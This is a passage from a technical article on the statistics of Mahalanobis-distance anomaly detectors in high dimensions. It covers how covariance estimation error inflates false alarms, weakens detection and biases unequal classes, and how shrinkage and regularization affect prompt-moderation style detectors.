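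The following table gives the false alarm rate at d = 4096 for both thresholds when the intended rate is 1%.

| Examples n | γ | Average score of new benign inputs | Rate with chi-squared threshold | Rate with threshold from fitting scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.5 | 8,196 | 100% | 100% |
| 16,384 | 0.25 | 5,462 | 100% | 100% |
| 40,960 | 0.1 | 4,551 | 99% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 0.041 | 4,271 | 34% | 36% |
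| 185,000 | 0.022 | 4,189 | 10% | 10% |
| 409,600 | 0.01 | 4,137 | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0041 | 4,113 | 1.6% | 1.7% |

Industrial quality control has long treated the two kinds of input separately. According to its documentation, the statistics package JMP calculates limits differently for charts that plot the same data used to set the limits and charts that compare new data with a historical set. It uses the Beta distribution for the first kind.

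Work on language models does not always make this distinction. Chen and colleagues convert the Mahalanobis distance of a prompt to a value between 0 and 1, in one variant by interpolating between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training distances. A conversion that preserves the order of the scores does not change AUROC. But with a plain covariance at γ = 0.5, every new benign prompt would be above the 95th percentile of the training distances, so a value of 1 would not indicate how unusual a prompt was.

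*Class Distillation with Mahalanobis Contrast* (2025), which presents a text classification method, avoids the mismatch by adding each new input to the sample before computing the mean and covariance. The new input is then one of the fitting inputs, so the method compares its score with a threshold from the Beta distribution. For Gaussian data, this test is exact and equivalent to using the F distribution on the ordinary score. Another remedy is to set the threshold using scores from benign examples held out of the fit, which does not rely on a Gaussian formula.

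### Why a small γ is not enough

At n = 100,000 there are more than 24 examples per dimension and the average score is only 4% too high, yet a third of benign inputs trigger an alarm. The reason is that the error has to be small compared with the spread of the scores, not compared with their average. For small γ, the average rises by

d/(1 − γ) − d ≈ d²/n

and the ideal scores have a standard deviation of √(2d). Dividing the first by the second gives the shift in standard deviations:

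d²/(n√(2d)) = d^(3/2) / (√2 · n)

The chi-squared threshold is reliable only if this ratio is small, which requires n to be well above d^(3/2)/√2. At d = 4096, that value is about 185,000. With that many examples, benign scores are one standard deviation too high and the false alarm rate is about 10%. Getting the rate down to 1.1% would take roughly five million examples.

The requirement is much easier to meet in fewer dimensions. The 2018 CIFAR-10 detector used 512 dimensions, for which d^(3/2)/√2 is 8,192, well below its 50,000 images. If the activations had been exactly Gaussian, a chi-squared threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate would have given about 1.6%. An eightfold increase in dimension, from 512 to 4096, multiplies the number of examples needed by about 23.

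The exponent 3/2 also appears in a theorem about a closely related statistic. In *On the Phase Transition of Wilk's Phenomenon*, He, Meng and colleagues (2020) study the likelihood-ratio test of whether the mean of a Gaussian population equals a given value. The test uses the estimated covariance to measure how far the sample mean, rather than a single new input, lies from that value. They prove that the test's chi-squared approximation holds in the limit if and only if n grows faster than d^(3/2). A standard rescaling, the Bartlett correction, relaxes this condition to n growing faster than d^(5/4). For tests of the covariance matrix itself, the uncorrected approximation requires n to grow faster than d².

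### With no more examples than dimensions

Pires and Branco prove that when n ≤ d and the detector uses the pseudo-inverse, every fitting input has the same score, (n − 1)²/n, provided the points are in general position. That condition excludes redundancies such as duplicate points.

The covariance now has n − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, so by the identity above, the n scores add up to (n − 1)² instead of (n − 1)d. Each score is at most (n − 1)²/n by the bound above, so the scores can reach that total only if every score equals the bound.

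With 1,000 fitting prompts, each one scores 998.0, however unusual it is and whether or not the data are Gaussian. Because the scores are all equal, a percentile of them is meaningless as a threshold. Pires and Branco also show that all pairs of fitting points are equally far apart after whitening, and compare the data cloud to an empty shell that looks the same whatever the data.

New inputs do not share this common score, so the false alarm rate can be lower or higher than intended. With 1,000 examples in 4096 dimensions and equal true variances, new benign inputs score about 323 on average. A threshold just above the fitting inputs' score of 998 would flag none of them, and an anomaly would have to score about three times the benign average to be flagged. With 3,000 examples, the fitting inputs all score 2,998 but new benign inputs average about 8,200, so a threshold just above 2,998 would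 flag all of them. With equal true variances, the average new benign input scores above every fitting input if n is between about d/2 and 2d.

*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* suggests the pseudo-inverse as one cause of the poor detection it found with few examples. Outlier detectors promoted for high-dimensional data can also fail when samples are few. Pires and Branco tested five of them on 500 simulated Gaussian data sets, whose sizes, means and covariances matched those of a data set with 62 tissue samples and 2,000 gene measurements per sample. They set each detector to flag 2.5% of normal samples, or one false alarm on average in a group of 40. The median false alarm counts in a group of that size were 12, 4, 17, 2 and 2. When they repeated the simulation with only five variables, four of the five detectors came closer to the intended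 rate.

### The 2022 simulations

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, measured the gap between fitting and new inputs. They fitted a detector to n points from a Gaussian with independent coordinates of variance 1, then tested it on n new points from the same Gaussian. With n = 5,000, the test points lay further outside the fitted distribution as the dimension d grew. The minimum covariance determinant, an estimator designed to resist outliers, made the gap larger even when n was more than five times d.

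At d = 2000, close to the size of the last layer in common image classifiers, Maciejewski and colleagues conclude that the detector cannot recognise an anomaly unless its (unsquared) Mahalanobis distance exceeds 62 with 5,000 examples, or 50 with 20,000. Under the F law, a typical benign test point is at a distance of 57.8 with 5,000 examples and 47.1 with 20,000. Both limits are at the upper edge of the benign scores; when squared, they are about 3.7 standard deviations above the average squared score. With the true covariance, the same edge would be at a distance of about 47.

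These limits are not a sharp boundary between detectable and undetectable anomalies. In a second simulation, Maciejewski and colleagues shifted the anomalous points a distance of 8 from the benign mean. They reported that the detector could not tell the two groups apart with 5,000 examples but separated them better with 50,000. Their measure of separation, Welch's t-statistic, rose from 39 to 154, but it also grows with the number of test points, which they increased tenfold at the same time.

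The formulas for Gaussian data reproduce both values to within one unit. They also give the AUROC, which rises only from about 0.71 to 0.75. A detector with the true covariance would reach about 0.76, so most of the difficulty in this example comes from how close the anomalies are to the benign data. Estimation error mainly distorts the absolute level of the scores, which makes any threshold that ignores the error unreliable.

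The detector failed more severely in a third simulation, where the benign data formed two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, with 1,000 fitting points in each. Using a tied covariance, it had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is chance level. The local outlier factor, which compares how densely points are packed around an input and around its neighbours, stayed above 0.8. This sample size is the worst for the detector because estimating two means from 2,000 points leaves the covariance matrix with a rank of at most 1,998, just too low to invert. With 10,000 points per cluster, the detector's performance came closer to that of the local outlier factor.

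Maciejewski and colleagues found the same gap in real networks. They compared the distances of training and test images in a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with 2,048 activations in its last layer and 5,000 training images per class. Welch's t-statistic for the gap averaged 40 with a separate covariance for each class (γ ≈ 0.41) and was about 9 with a tied covariance (γ ≈ 0.04).

Euclidean distance, which uses no covariance, also gave about 9, so covariance estimation can't explain the whole gap. Some of it probably arises because the network had learned from those same training images. Formulas that treat fitting and test activations as draws from one distribution leave out this effect, so they may understate the false alarm rate when the network and the detector share training data.

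Reducing the estimation error did not always improve the ranking either. The tied covariance was estimated from ten times as many images as each separate one. Its AUROC was higher when the anomalies were house numbers (0.91 against 0.89), but lower when they were photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar data set with different classes (0.78 against 0.86).

### A robot that inspects gauges

Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, report how a Mahalanobis detector performed with a very small data set. Their robot points a camera at pressure gauges and has to decide whether it has a good view, has failed in a familiar way, such as missing part of the gauge, or faces an unfamiliar problem, such as glare. Two networks predict the next video frame, one trained on successes and the other on failures. A score measures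 how much a new video differs from those each network was trained on. An unfamiliar problem should differ from both sets.

Ho and colleagues tried seven scores and set the threshold for each at a chosen percentile of its values on calibration videos (45 successes and 37 failures). The test set had another 45 successes and 37 failures, plus 53 unfamiliar cases. Each video lasted about ten seconds, and consecutive frames were often nearly identical, so there were far fewer independent samples than frames.

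The Mahalanobis score identified all 53 unfamiliar cases at every threshold, more than any other score. It also gave the earliest warnings, on average six seconds before a human observer recognised the problem. Ho and colleagues nevertheless judged it unreliable, because it overfitted the calibration set and tended to flag good but visually different videos as unfamiliar. A detector that flags nearly every input would also detect all the anomalies early.

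The reported accuracy on ordinary videos is weak evidence about false alarms on new videos, because it repeats the chosen percentile. For both successes and known failures, it is exactly 90% with the threshold at the 90th percentile and exactly 95% at the 95th. No whole number of videos out of 45 or 37 gives either percentage.

Ho and colleagues preferred a score based on the error in the network's predictions, which needs no covariance matrix and classified more than 90% of each group correctly at the 90th percentile. They also tried shrinkage and a projection onto fewer directions with the Mahalanobis score. Both made the score more stable but removed much of the difference between ordinary and unfamiliar videos.

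## How estimation error hides real anomalies and favours the larger class

Correcting the threshold, with either the F distribution or held-out benign examples, restores the 1% false alarm rate but not all of the detection power. Estimation error spreads out the benign scores, so the corrected threshold must be higher, and more anomalies fall below it.

### What the one-class score loses

Suppose anomalous activations have the same covariance as benign ones, but their mean is at a true squared Mahalanobis distance Δ² from the benign mean. If the detector used the true covariance, anomalies would score Δ² higher than benign inputs on average. Benign scores would have a standard deviation of √(2d), so the two group means would be Δ²/√(2d) standard deviations apart.

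Estimating the covariance changes both quantities. The shift is a fixed deviation, so the plain inverse multiplies its squared length by about 1/(1 − γ). The variance of the benign scores is 2 · trace(W⁻²), which rises from 2d to about 2d/(1 − γ)³. The separation becomes

[Δ²/(1 − γ)] / √(2d/(1 − γ)³) = Δ²√(1 − γ) / √(2d)

Estimation therefore makes anomalies harder to detect by a factor of √(1 − γ). This happens because it weights directions unevenly, which gives the benign scores the same relative spread as an evenly weighted sum over only d(1 − γ) directions.

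The table applies this to d = 4096 and an anomaly with Δ² = 300. Each threshold is set to flag exactly 1% of benign inputs.

| Examples n | √(1 − γ) | Separation in standard deviations | Anomalies detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True covariance | 1 | 3.3 | 81% | 0.99 |
| 10d = 40,960 | 0.95 | 3.1 | 77% | 0.98 |
| 2d = 8,192 | 0.71 | 2.3 | 47% | 0.95 |
| 1.1d ≈ 4,506 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 8% | 0.75 |

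With 8,192 examples, the AUROC still looks excellent, but the detector misses more than half of the anomalies. The formula also accounts for the small gain in the simulation where Maciejewski and colleagues shifted the anomalies by a distance of 8, since going from 5,000 to 50,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions raises the factor only from 0.77 to 0.98.

The same loss occurs in Hotelling's T² test, which uses a Mahalanobis distance between two sample means to decide whether two populations differ. *Effect of High Dimension* (Bai and Saranadasa, 1996) derives the test's power for high-dimensional data. *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (Wang and Jiang, 2018) notes that √(1 − γ) also appears in that result and in the portfolio problem that El Karoui studied.

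### The radar engineers' rule

Reed, Mallett and Brennan published a version of this result for radar in 1974. An array of N sensors looks for a target whose signature v is known, in noise whose covariance is not. The receiver estimates the covariance from K samples of noise and weights the sensors by Σ̂⁻¹v. Besson (2021), in *A short overview of adaptive multichannel filters SNR loss analysis*, derives what this costs. Divide the signal-to-noise ratio that the receiver achieves by the ratio it would achieve with the true covariance. For Gaussian noise the result follows a beta distribution that depends only on N and K, and its average is

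(K − N + 2)/(K + 1)

This equals one half when K = 2N − 3, which gives the rule that an array with about two samples per sensor loses half its signal-to-noise ratio, or 3 decibels. *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Beamforming Under Finite Training* (2026) still uses this rule as its benchmark. An array of 16 sensors needs 29 samples to keep the loss to 3 decibels, and a 4096-dimensional activation would need 8,189.

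For large arrays, the average is close to 1 − γ, the square of the factor in the table. The two results agree because engineers measure signal-to-noise ratio as power and the table measures separation in standard deviations, so half the power corresponds to 0.71 of the separation.

Besson also shows that the loss can be much worse if the training samples contain the target signal. A detector has the same problem when some of its "benign" fitting prompts are harmful. Suppose 1% of the fitting prompts have the shift in the table, Δ² = 300. They raise the variance along that direction from 1 to about 4, so the detector divides the anomaly's squared distance by about 4. The separation drops from 3.3 standard deviations to 0.8, and more data with the same contamination would not restore it.

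### Two classes with a tied covariance

A one-class detector adds up noise from all d directions because it doesn't know where the anomaly will be. Someone with harmful examples can look along a single direction, and the discriminant L(x) with a tied covariance does this. Let n now be the total number of examples, half of them harmful and half benign, and let Δ² be the true squared distance between the class means. With all parameters known, the error rate is Φ(−Δ/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With all of them estimated, Wang and Jiang prove that for Gaussian data with γ below 1 the error rate converges to

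Φ( −Δ²√(1 − γ) / (2√(Δ² + 4γ)) )

The discriminant projects each input onto w = Σ̂⁻¹(μ̂_h − μ̂_b). Along w, each true class mean lies about Δ²/(2(1 − γ)) from the boundary, and the inputs have a standard deviation of √((Δ² + 4γ)/(1 − γ)³). Dividing this distance by the standard deviation gives the formula. The term 4γ is the squared length of the noise in the estimated difference between the means, since each mean is estimated from n/2 examples and contributes 2γ. *Intrinsic Dimensionality and Small Sample Properties of Classifiers* splits the error similarly, with one term for the means and another for the covariance.

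Most of the added error comes from estimating the covariance. When Δ = 4.65, the best possible error is 1%. With n = 1.1d, estimating only the means would raise it to 1.6%, while estimating only the covariance would raise it to 24%.

Even so, the two-class detector can find differences that the one-class score would almost always miss. At d = 4096, a shift of Δ = 4.65 raises the one-class score by only 0.24 standard deviations, even with the true covariance. For the same shift, a discriminant trained on 8,192 labelled examples would misclassify 5.8% of inputs. This fits the earlier result from Bai, Jones and colleagues, whose linear classifier overtook the Mahalanobis score with only ten harmful prompts.

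Wang and Jiang tested how the true covariance affects the error in simulations with 200 examples and between 10 and 190 dimensions. The error of the plain discriminant grew with the dimension but hardly changed as they varied the correlation between coordinates from −0.9 to 0.9. They also tested naive Bayes, which ignores correlations and did steadily worse as they grew. Naive Bayes avoids the factor √(1 − γ) if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

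### The peak at n = d

As n falls towards d, √(1 − γ) goes to zero and the error goes to Φ(0), or one half. The smallest sample eigenvalues are then so close to zero that a few directions dominate w. Those directions arise from sampling noise and carry almost no information about the difference between the classes.

With still fewer examples the performance can recover. The detector now has to use the pseudo-inverse, and the smallest eigenvalue that this inverts, about (√γ − 1)², moves away from zero again. If all true variances are equal, repeating the calculation above replaces √(1 − γ) with

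√(γ − 1) / γ

This is zero at n = d, reaches its maximum of 0.5 at n = d/2, and then declines because the detector is discarding too many directions. For Δ = 4.65, the limiting errors are:

| n/d | Examples at d = 4096 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1,024 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 2,048 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 3,686 | 26% |
| 1 | 4,096 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 4,506 | 26% |
| 2 | 8,192 | 5.8% |
| 10 | 40,960 | 1.4% |

Someone who started with 2,048 examples would need about 5,200 to do as well again. The same factor applies to the one-class separation. A detector fitted to 1,000 prompts keeps 0.43 of the ideal separation, compared with 0.30 with 4,506.

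Researchers call this peaking, and *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) dates its first observation to 1989. In *Expected classification error of the Fisher linear classifier with pseudo-inverse covariance matrix* (1998), Raudys and Duin explained it with an approximate error formula for Gaussian classes. More data helps by improving the estimated means and letting the pseudo-inverse keep more directions. But the added directions have small eigenvalues that are hard to estimate, and near n = d the resulting error outweighs these gains.

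Krijthe and Loog (2016), in *The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning*, tested that explanation. They added two examples at a time to a small fitting set, but kept the number of directions along which they inverted the covariance matrix the same. The error then tended to fall, so the rise seems to come from the extra directions and not from the extra data. They also added unlabelled examples, which improve the covariance estimate but not the class means. Below n = d the error climbed more steeply than with labelled examples, and after the peak it fell more slowly. On most of their eight benchmark data sets, the unlabelled data seemed unlikely ever to help. Adding thousands of unlabelled prompts to a few hundred labelled ones to improve the covariance estimate could cause the same problem.

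The recovery below n = d does not justify discarding data and relying on the pseudo-inverse. The factor √(γ − 1)/γ assumes equal variances, and results on real activations can be better or worse. The pseudo-inverse can also be numerically unstable. In *Structure and Regularization of Fused Objectives in Kernel Discriminant Analysis* (2026), which covers a nonlinear relative of this discriminant, changing the inputs by one part in 10¹² affected the pseudo-inverse classifiers. Regularized versions had higher average accuracy on all six small data sets. Regularization can also remove the peak, according to *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021).

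### Unequal classes with a tied covariance

Safety data sets usually hold far more benign prompts than harmful ones. The mean of the smaller class is then noisier, and noise in a mean makes every input look farther from it. With n_c examples in class c, the noise adds about (d/n_c)/(1 − γ) to the squared distance. When the classes are equal these additions cancel in L(x), but otherwise they push inputs towards the larger class. Wang and Jiang show that the error for harmful inputs converges to

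Φ( −(Δ² − d/n_h + d/n_b)√(1 − γ) / (2√(Δ² + d/n_h + d/n_b)) )

For benign inputs the signs of d/n_h and d/n_b in the first bracket are reversed.

With 10,000 benign and 2,000 harmful examples in 1,024 dimensions, the bias is mild. At Δ = 4.65, the detector misses 1.6% of harmful inputs and flags 1.3% of benign ones. With 10,000 benign and 100 harmful examples in 4,096 dimensions, it misses 82% of harmful inputs and flags 0.1% of benign ones.

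Wang and Jiang correct the bias by adding a constant to L(x):

(n − 2)/(n − d − 3) · ( d/(2n_h) − d/(2n_b) )

Moran and Murphy had derived the same correction in 1979. In the second example the constant is about 34, and adding it brings both error rates to 15%. Wang and Jiang prove that no other constant gives a lower limiting error for the same direction w. The correction leaves the AUROC unchanged.

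The same effect raises the false alarm rate for rare kinds of benign input when a one-class detector uses the distance to the nearest of several class means. With d = 4096, γ = 0.1 and a threshold that flags 1% of inputs from the common kinds, the detector would flag nearly 3% of inputs from a kind with only 100 fitting examples.

### Unequal classes with separate covariances

Separate covariances make the bias far larger, because each class has its own ratio of dimensions to examples. With 1,024 dimensions, the plain inverse of the sample covariance inflates squared distances by a factor of 10,000/8,976 ≈ 1.11 for the 10,000 benign examples and 2,000/976 ≈ 2.05 for the 2,000 harmful ones.

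Suppose the two classes have the same true covariance, but the detector estimates a separate one for each. An input's true squared distance from its own class mean averages 1,024. The estimate averages about 1,141 for benign inputs and 2,103 for harmful ones. Half the difference enters L(x), which gives a bias of −481 towards the benign class.

The log-determinant term offsets part of it. Cai, Liang and Zhou (2013), in *Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix*, show that the log-determinant of a sample covariance matrix is too low by an amount that depends only on n and d:

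E[log|Σ̂|] − log|Σ| ≈ ∑ log(1 − k/n), summed over k = 1, …, d

The sum is −54 for the benign class and −324 for the harmful class. Half the difference between these sums adds 135 to L(x), which brings the total bias to −346. For harmful inputs, the distance between the means contributes about +0.56Δ², and L(x) varies by about 53 from one input to the next. Even at Δ² = 300, where a detector using the true parameters would separate the classes almost perfectly, the detector using estimated parameters would call about 99.9% of harmful inputs benign.

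Both biases are predictable, so one can remove them by dividing out the two inflation factors and subtracting the log-determinant sums. After the subtraction, the log-determinants have a standard deviation of only 0.5 and 1.2. The uneven weighting of directions remains, however. The results for Δ = 4.65 are:

| Detector | Harmful inputs missed | Benign inputs flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| True parameters | 1% | 1% | 0.9995 |
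| Tied covariance | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.999 |
| Separate covariances | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 0.67 |
| Separate covariances, biases removed | about 33% | about 33% | 0.73 |

Discarding 8,000 benign examples to make the classes equal would also remove the bias, but the error would then be about 37%.

This comparison favours the tied covariance because the classes share one. Elkhalil, Kammoun and colleagues (2017), in *A Large Dimensional Study of Regularized Discriminant Analysis*, analysed regularized forms of both methods, which shrink the covariance before inverting it. As the dimension grows, the version with separate covariances needs an increasing distance between the class means, while a constant distance is enough for the tied version. But the tied version appears to gain nothing from a difference between the covariances, whereas the version with separate covariances can detect a class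 by that difference alone.

Regularization alone does not remove the bias. Bejaoui, Elkhalil and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Design of Quadratic Discriminant Analysis Classifier in Imbalanced Settings*, simulated two classes in 1,000 dimensions, one with 500 training examples and the other with 1,000. The regularized score had the same sign for every test input, so the classifier put them all in one class. They attribute this to the difference in noise between the two covariance estimates, which outweighs the information about the class.

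Their correction starts by giving each class its own regularization strength. They replace the inverse for class c by (I + κ_cΣ̂_c)⁻¹, where a smaller κ_c means stronger shrinkage towards the identity matrix. The user chooses κ_h for the smaller class, and the larger class gets

κ_b = κ_h / (1 + κ_h δ (1 − n_h/n_b))

Here δ is a positive number that Bejaoui and colleagues estimate from the smaller class's covariance matrix. Since κ_b is below κ_h, the method shrinks the better-estimated covariance more, which makes the distortions in the two scores similar enough to cancel. It then replaces the log-determinant term with a constant that minimises the predicted error. On handwritten digits and recordings of brain activity, the corrected classifier beat the standard one and the other methods tested, and the standard one did worst of all when the classes were unequal.

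## Shrinking the covariance estimate

The plain detector loses most of its power because it divides by sample eigenvalues that are far too small. Shrinkage moves the estimated covariance towards a simpler matrix before the detector inverts it. This raises the small eigenvalues and makes the matrix invertible even when there are fewer examples than dimensions. The user has to choose the simpler matrix and how far to move towards it, and both choices affect which anomalies the detector can find.

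### Raising the small eigenvalues

The simplest method, ridge regularization, adds a constant λ to every diagonal entry of the covariance matrix:

s(x) = (x − μ̂)ᵀ (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ̂)

Adding a constant λ to each sample eigenvalue λⱼ leaves the principal directions the same and changes the weight along uⱼ from 1/λⱼ to 1/(λⱼ + λ). Chrabąszcz and colleagues use an estimator of this kind in their prompt moderator.

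Linear shrinkage takes a weighted average of the sample covariance and a multiple of the identity:

Σ̂_α = (1 − α)Σ̂ + α λ̄ I, where λ̄ = trace(Σ̂)/d

Here λ̄ is the average sample eigenvalue and α, the intensity, lies between 0 and 1. This shrinkage is the same as ridge regularization with λ = αλ̄/(1 − α), apart from an overall factor that does not affect how the detector ranks inputs. An intensity of 0.1 thus adds about 11% of the average variance to the variance in every direction.

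In 2004 Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published a way to compute α from the data without tuning. Their intensity minimizes the expected squared error of the matrix, E‖Σ̂_α − Σ‖², summed over all its entries. If λ̄ is treated as known, setting the derivative to zero gives

α = E‖Σ̂ − Σ‖² / (E‖Σ̂ − Σ‖² + ‖Σ − λ̄I‖²)

For Gaussian data without a dominant direction, the Ledoit–Wolf weight on the target, α, is close to γλ̄²/(γλ̄² + V), where γ is the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples, λ̄ is the mean of the true eigenvalues, and V is their variance. The term γλ̄² is the sampling error, and V measures how far the true covariance is from the target. Ledoit–Wolf therefore shrinks strongly when examples are scarce relative to the number of dimensions or when the true eigenvalues are similar.

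The table again assumes 8,192 examples in 4,096 dimensions. The true variance is 1 in every direction, so the correct weight is also 1 in every direction. The last column gives the detection rate for the earlier anomaly, with Δ² = 300 and a threshold that flags 1% of benign inputs.

| Intensity α | Weight at the smallest eigenvalue (0.086) | Weight at the largest eigenvalue (2.91) | Ratio | Anomalies detected |
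|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain) | 11.7 | 0.34 | 34 | 47% |
| 0.01 | 10.5 | 0.35 | 30 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 0.37 | 15 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.51 | 3.6 | 77% |

A shrinkage intensity of 0.1 halves the weight at the smallest eigenvalue and hardly changes the weight at the largest. With the true covariance, the detector would find 81% of the anomalies. But this example overstates the benefit of shrinkage, because the target happens to be the true covariance.

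Shrinkage changes the score more when there are fewer examples than dimensions. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.1, each direction that the pseudo-inverse would ignore gets a weight of 10, while the directions that the fitting data span get weights between 0.12 and 0.96. The score then mostly measures how far an input lies outside the span of the fitting data.

### Diagonal, tied and separate covariances

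A more drastic simplification keeps the variance of each coordinate and sets all other entries to zero. The inverse then exists whenever every coordinate varies, and each variance has a relative error of only about √(2/n). However, the detector then ignores correlations. In the two-dimensional example, where the coordinates of benign inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the diagonal score is 8 for A = (2, 2) and 2 for B = (1, −1), so the detector would rate the ordinary input A as more anomalous than the very rare input B.

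With several classes, one can also shrink each class's covariance towards the tied one. Jerome Friedman proposed this in 1989 under the name regularized discriminant analysis. For class c, with n_c of the n examples, the estimate is

Σ̂_c(β) = [(1 − β) n_c Σ̂_c + β n Σ̂] / [(1 − β) n_c + β n]

Here Σ̂ is the tied covariance. Setting β = 0 gives separate covariances and β = 1 gives the tied one. Friedman then shrinks the result towards a multiple of the identity. The formula gives the tied covariance more weight in small classes than in large ones. With 10,000 benign and 2,000 harmful examples and β = 0.1, the tied covariance makes up 12% of the benign estimate and 40% of the harmful one.

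A hierarchical Bayesian model can learn the mixing weight from the data. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, treat each class covariance as a random draw from an inverse Wishart distribution, a standard distribution over covariance matrices, centred on the tied covariance. Leaving out a small term for the class mean, the resulting estimate is

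Σ̃_c = [(ν₀ − d − 1) Σ̂ + n_c Σ̂_c] / (ν₀ − d − 1 + n_c)

The quantity ν₀ − d − 1 acts like a number of extra examples whose covariance equals the tied covariance. A very large ν₀ gives the tied detector, and a value just above d + 1 gives nearly separate covariances. Linderman and colleagues choose ν₀ by maximizing the likelihood of the fitting data.

Linderman and colleagues first checked whether classes have different covariances. For the 1,000 classes of the image collection ImageNet, pairs of estimated covariances differed by more than sampling error alone would produce. Modelling these differences helped on CIFAR-10 but hurt on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, with 512 dimensions and 5,000 images per class, the hierarchical model reached an AUROC of 0.906 on images similar to the training classes, against 0.898 for the tied version. On ImageNet, it reached 0.707 against 0.793. ImageNet has 768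 dimensions here and about 1,280 images per class, so γ for a separate covariance is about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for CIFAR-10. Linderman and colleagues attribute the poor result to overfitting despite the shared prior. They also suspect that a single number, ν₀, describes the variation between high-dimensional covariances poorly.

Diagonal versions did better on ImageNet. The best, with an AUROC of 0.810, gives each class one scale factor for all its variances, because the variances of a class tend to be all larger or all smaller than average. The diagonal versions still use the correlations that the classes share, because Linderman and colleagues first rotate the activations to make the average within-class covariance diagonal. On images very unlike the training classes, the diagonal versions had an AUROC of about 0.91, against about 0.93 for the tied version.

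### A separate correction for each eigenvalue

Linear shrinkage applies one straight-line rule to all the eigenvalues. Nonlinear shrinkage keeps the sample directions and gives each its own corrected variance φⱼ:

Σ̃ = ∑ⱼ φⱼ uⱼuⱼᵀ

The squared matrix error is smallest when φⱼ = uⱼᵀΣuⱼ, the true variance along the estimated direction. If all true variances are equal, every φⱼ is the same. For the earlier spike of 3 at γ = 0.5, the best replacement is 2.4, which is below the true value of 3. Simpler formulas exist for data with only a few spikes.

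Σ is unknown, but for large n and d the work of Ledoit and Péché makes it possible to calculate φⱼ from the sample eigenvalues alone. When γ is below 1,

φ(x) = x / |1 − γ − γ x m(x)|²

where m(x) is the limit of the average of 1/(λⱼ − z) as the complex number z approaches the eigenvalue x from above the real line. One can also compute the directions from part of the data and measure the variance of the rest along them.

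If the φⱼ were exact, the average score of a new benign input would be ∑ⱼ uⱼᵀΣuⱼ/φⱼ = d for any Σ, apart from a small error from estimating the mean. This matches the mean of the chi-squared law. The standard deviation would still exceed the chi-squared value of √(2d), because the components of new data along the estimated directions remain correlated. Nonlinear shrinkage therefore corrects the average benign score, but a chi-squared threshold would still give somewhat too many false alarms.

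### How the error depends on λ

For a two-class detector with a tied covariance and a ridge term, random matrix theory predicts the error for any λ. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, assume equally large classes and a difference between the class means that is spread randomly over all coordinates. Let r² be the squared length of half that difference. The error converges to Φ(−Θ), where

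Θ = r²τ / √(r²η + ξ)

τ = λmv, η = (v − λv′)/γ, ξ = v′/v² − 1

The quantities on the second line are computed from the sample eigenvalues λⱼ. If m is the average of 1/(λⱼ + λ) and m₂ is the average of 1/(λⱼ + λ)², then v = γm + (1 − γ)/λ and v′ = γm₂ + (1 − γ)/λ². Apart from a common factor, r²τ is the distance from each class mean to the boundary. The two terms under the root are variances of the inputs along the estimated direction, and ξ comes from noise in the estimated means.

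A small λ removes most of the peak at n = d. With equal true variances and Δ = 4.65, the error there falls from 50% to 18% for λ = 0.01, 7% for λ = 0.1 and 2.4% for λ = 1.

The best λ depends heavily on the true eigenvalues. The following table applies the formula at γ = 0.5 to two covariances with an average variance of 1. In the first, every direction has a variance of 1, and in the second, half the directions have a variance of 0.1 and half have a variance of 1.9. The best possible error is 1% in both.

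| λ | Error, equal variances | Error, quiet and loud directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain) | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 0.03 | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| 0.62 | 2.0% | 10% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 13% |
| Infinite (no covariance) | 1.3% | 23% |

When the variances are equal, the covariance matrix contains no useful information, so the best detector ignores it. In the second case, where the variances differ, 95% of the squared Mahalanobis distance between the classes lies in the low-variance directions. Shrinkage with a small λ stabilizes the inverse covariance in those directions, but a large λ removes the signal.

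Simulations by Dobriban and Wager agree with their formula at moderate sizes. With 500 examples in 500 dimensions and correlations that decay with the distance between coordinates, the plain detector did badly. A small positive λ worked well when neighbouring coordinates were strongly correlated. Dobriban and Wager also compared two problems whose covariances had similar ratios of largest to smallest eigenvalue and whose lowest possible error was 1%. The regularized detector made far more errors on one than on the other, so its performance depends on the full set of eigenvalues, not only on this ratio.

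Tuning λ does not generally recover the best possible detector. For classification, Dobriban and Wager call ridge regularization "merely a heuristic" and show that the regularized classifier's direction usually stays at an angle to the ideal one, even when the classes are very far apart.

### Matrix error and detection error

Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage minimizes the squared error of the covariance matrix, whereas the table reports the detector's error. For the quiet and loud directions, it chooses α ≈ 0.38, which corresponds to λ ≈ 0.62. This makes the matrix as accurate as this kind of shrinkage can, but the detector's error is 10%, compared with 5.8% for the plain inverse. Squared matrix error counts a mistake of 0.1 equally in every direction, but for detection the same mistake hardly matters where the variance is 1.9 and is serious where it is 0.1.

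The one-class detector has the same problem. For an anomaly with Δ² = 300 that lies entirely in the low-variance directions, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage lowers the detection rate from 47% to about 5%. If the anomaly is instead spread evenly over all directions after whitening, shrinkage raises the rate from 47% to 54%.

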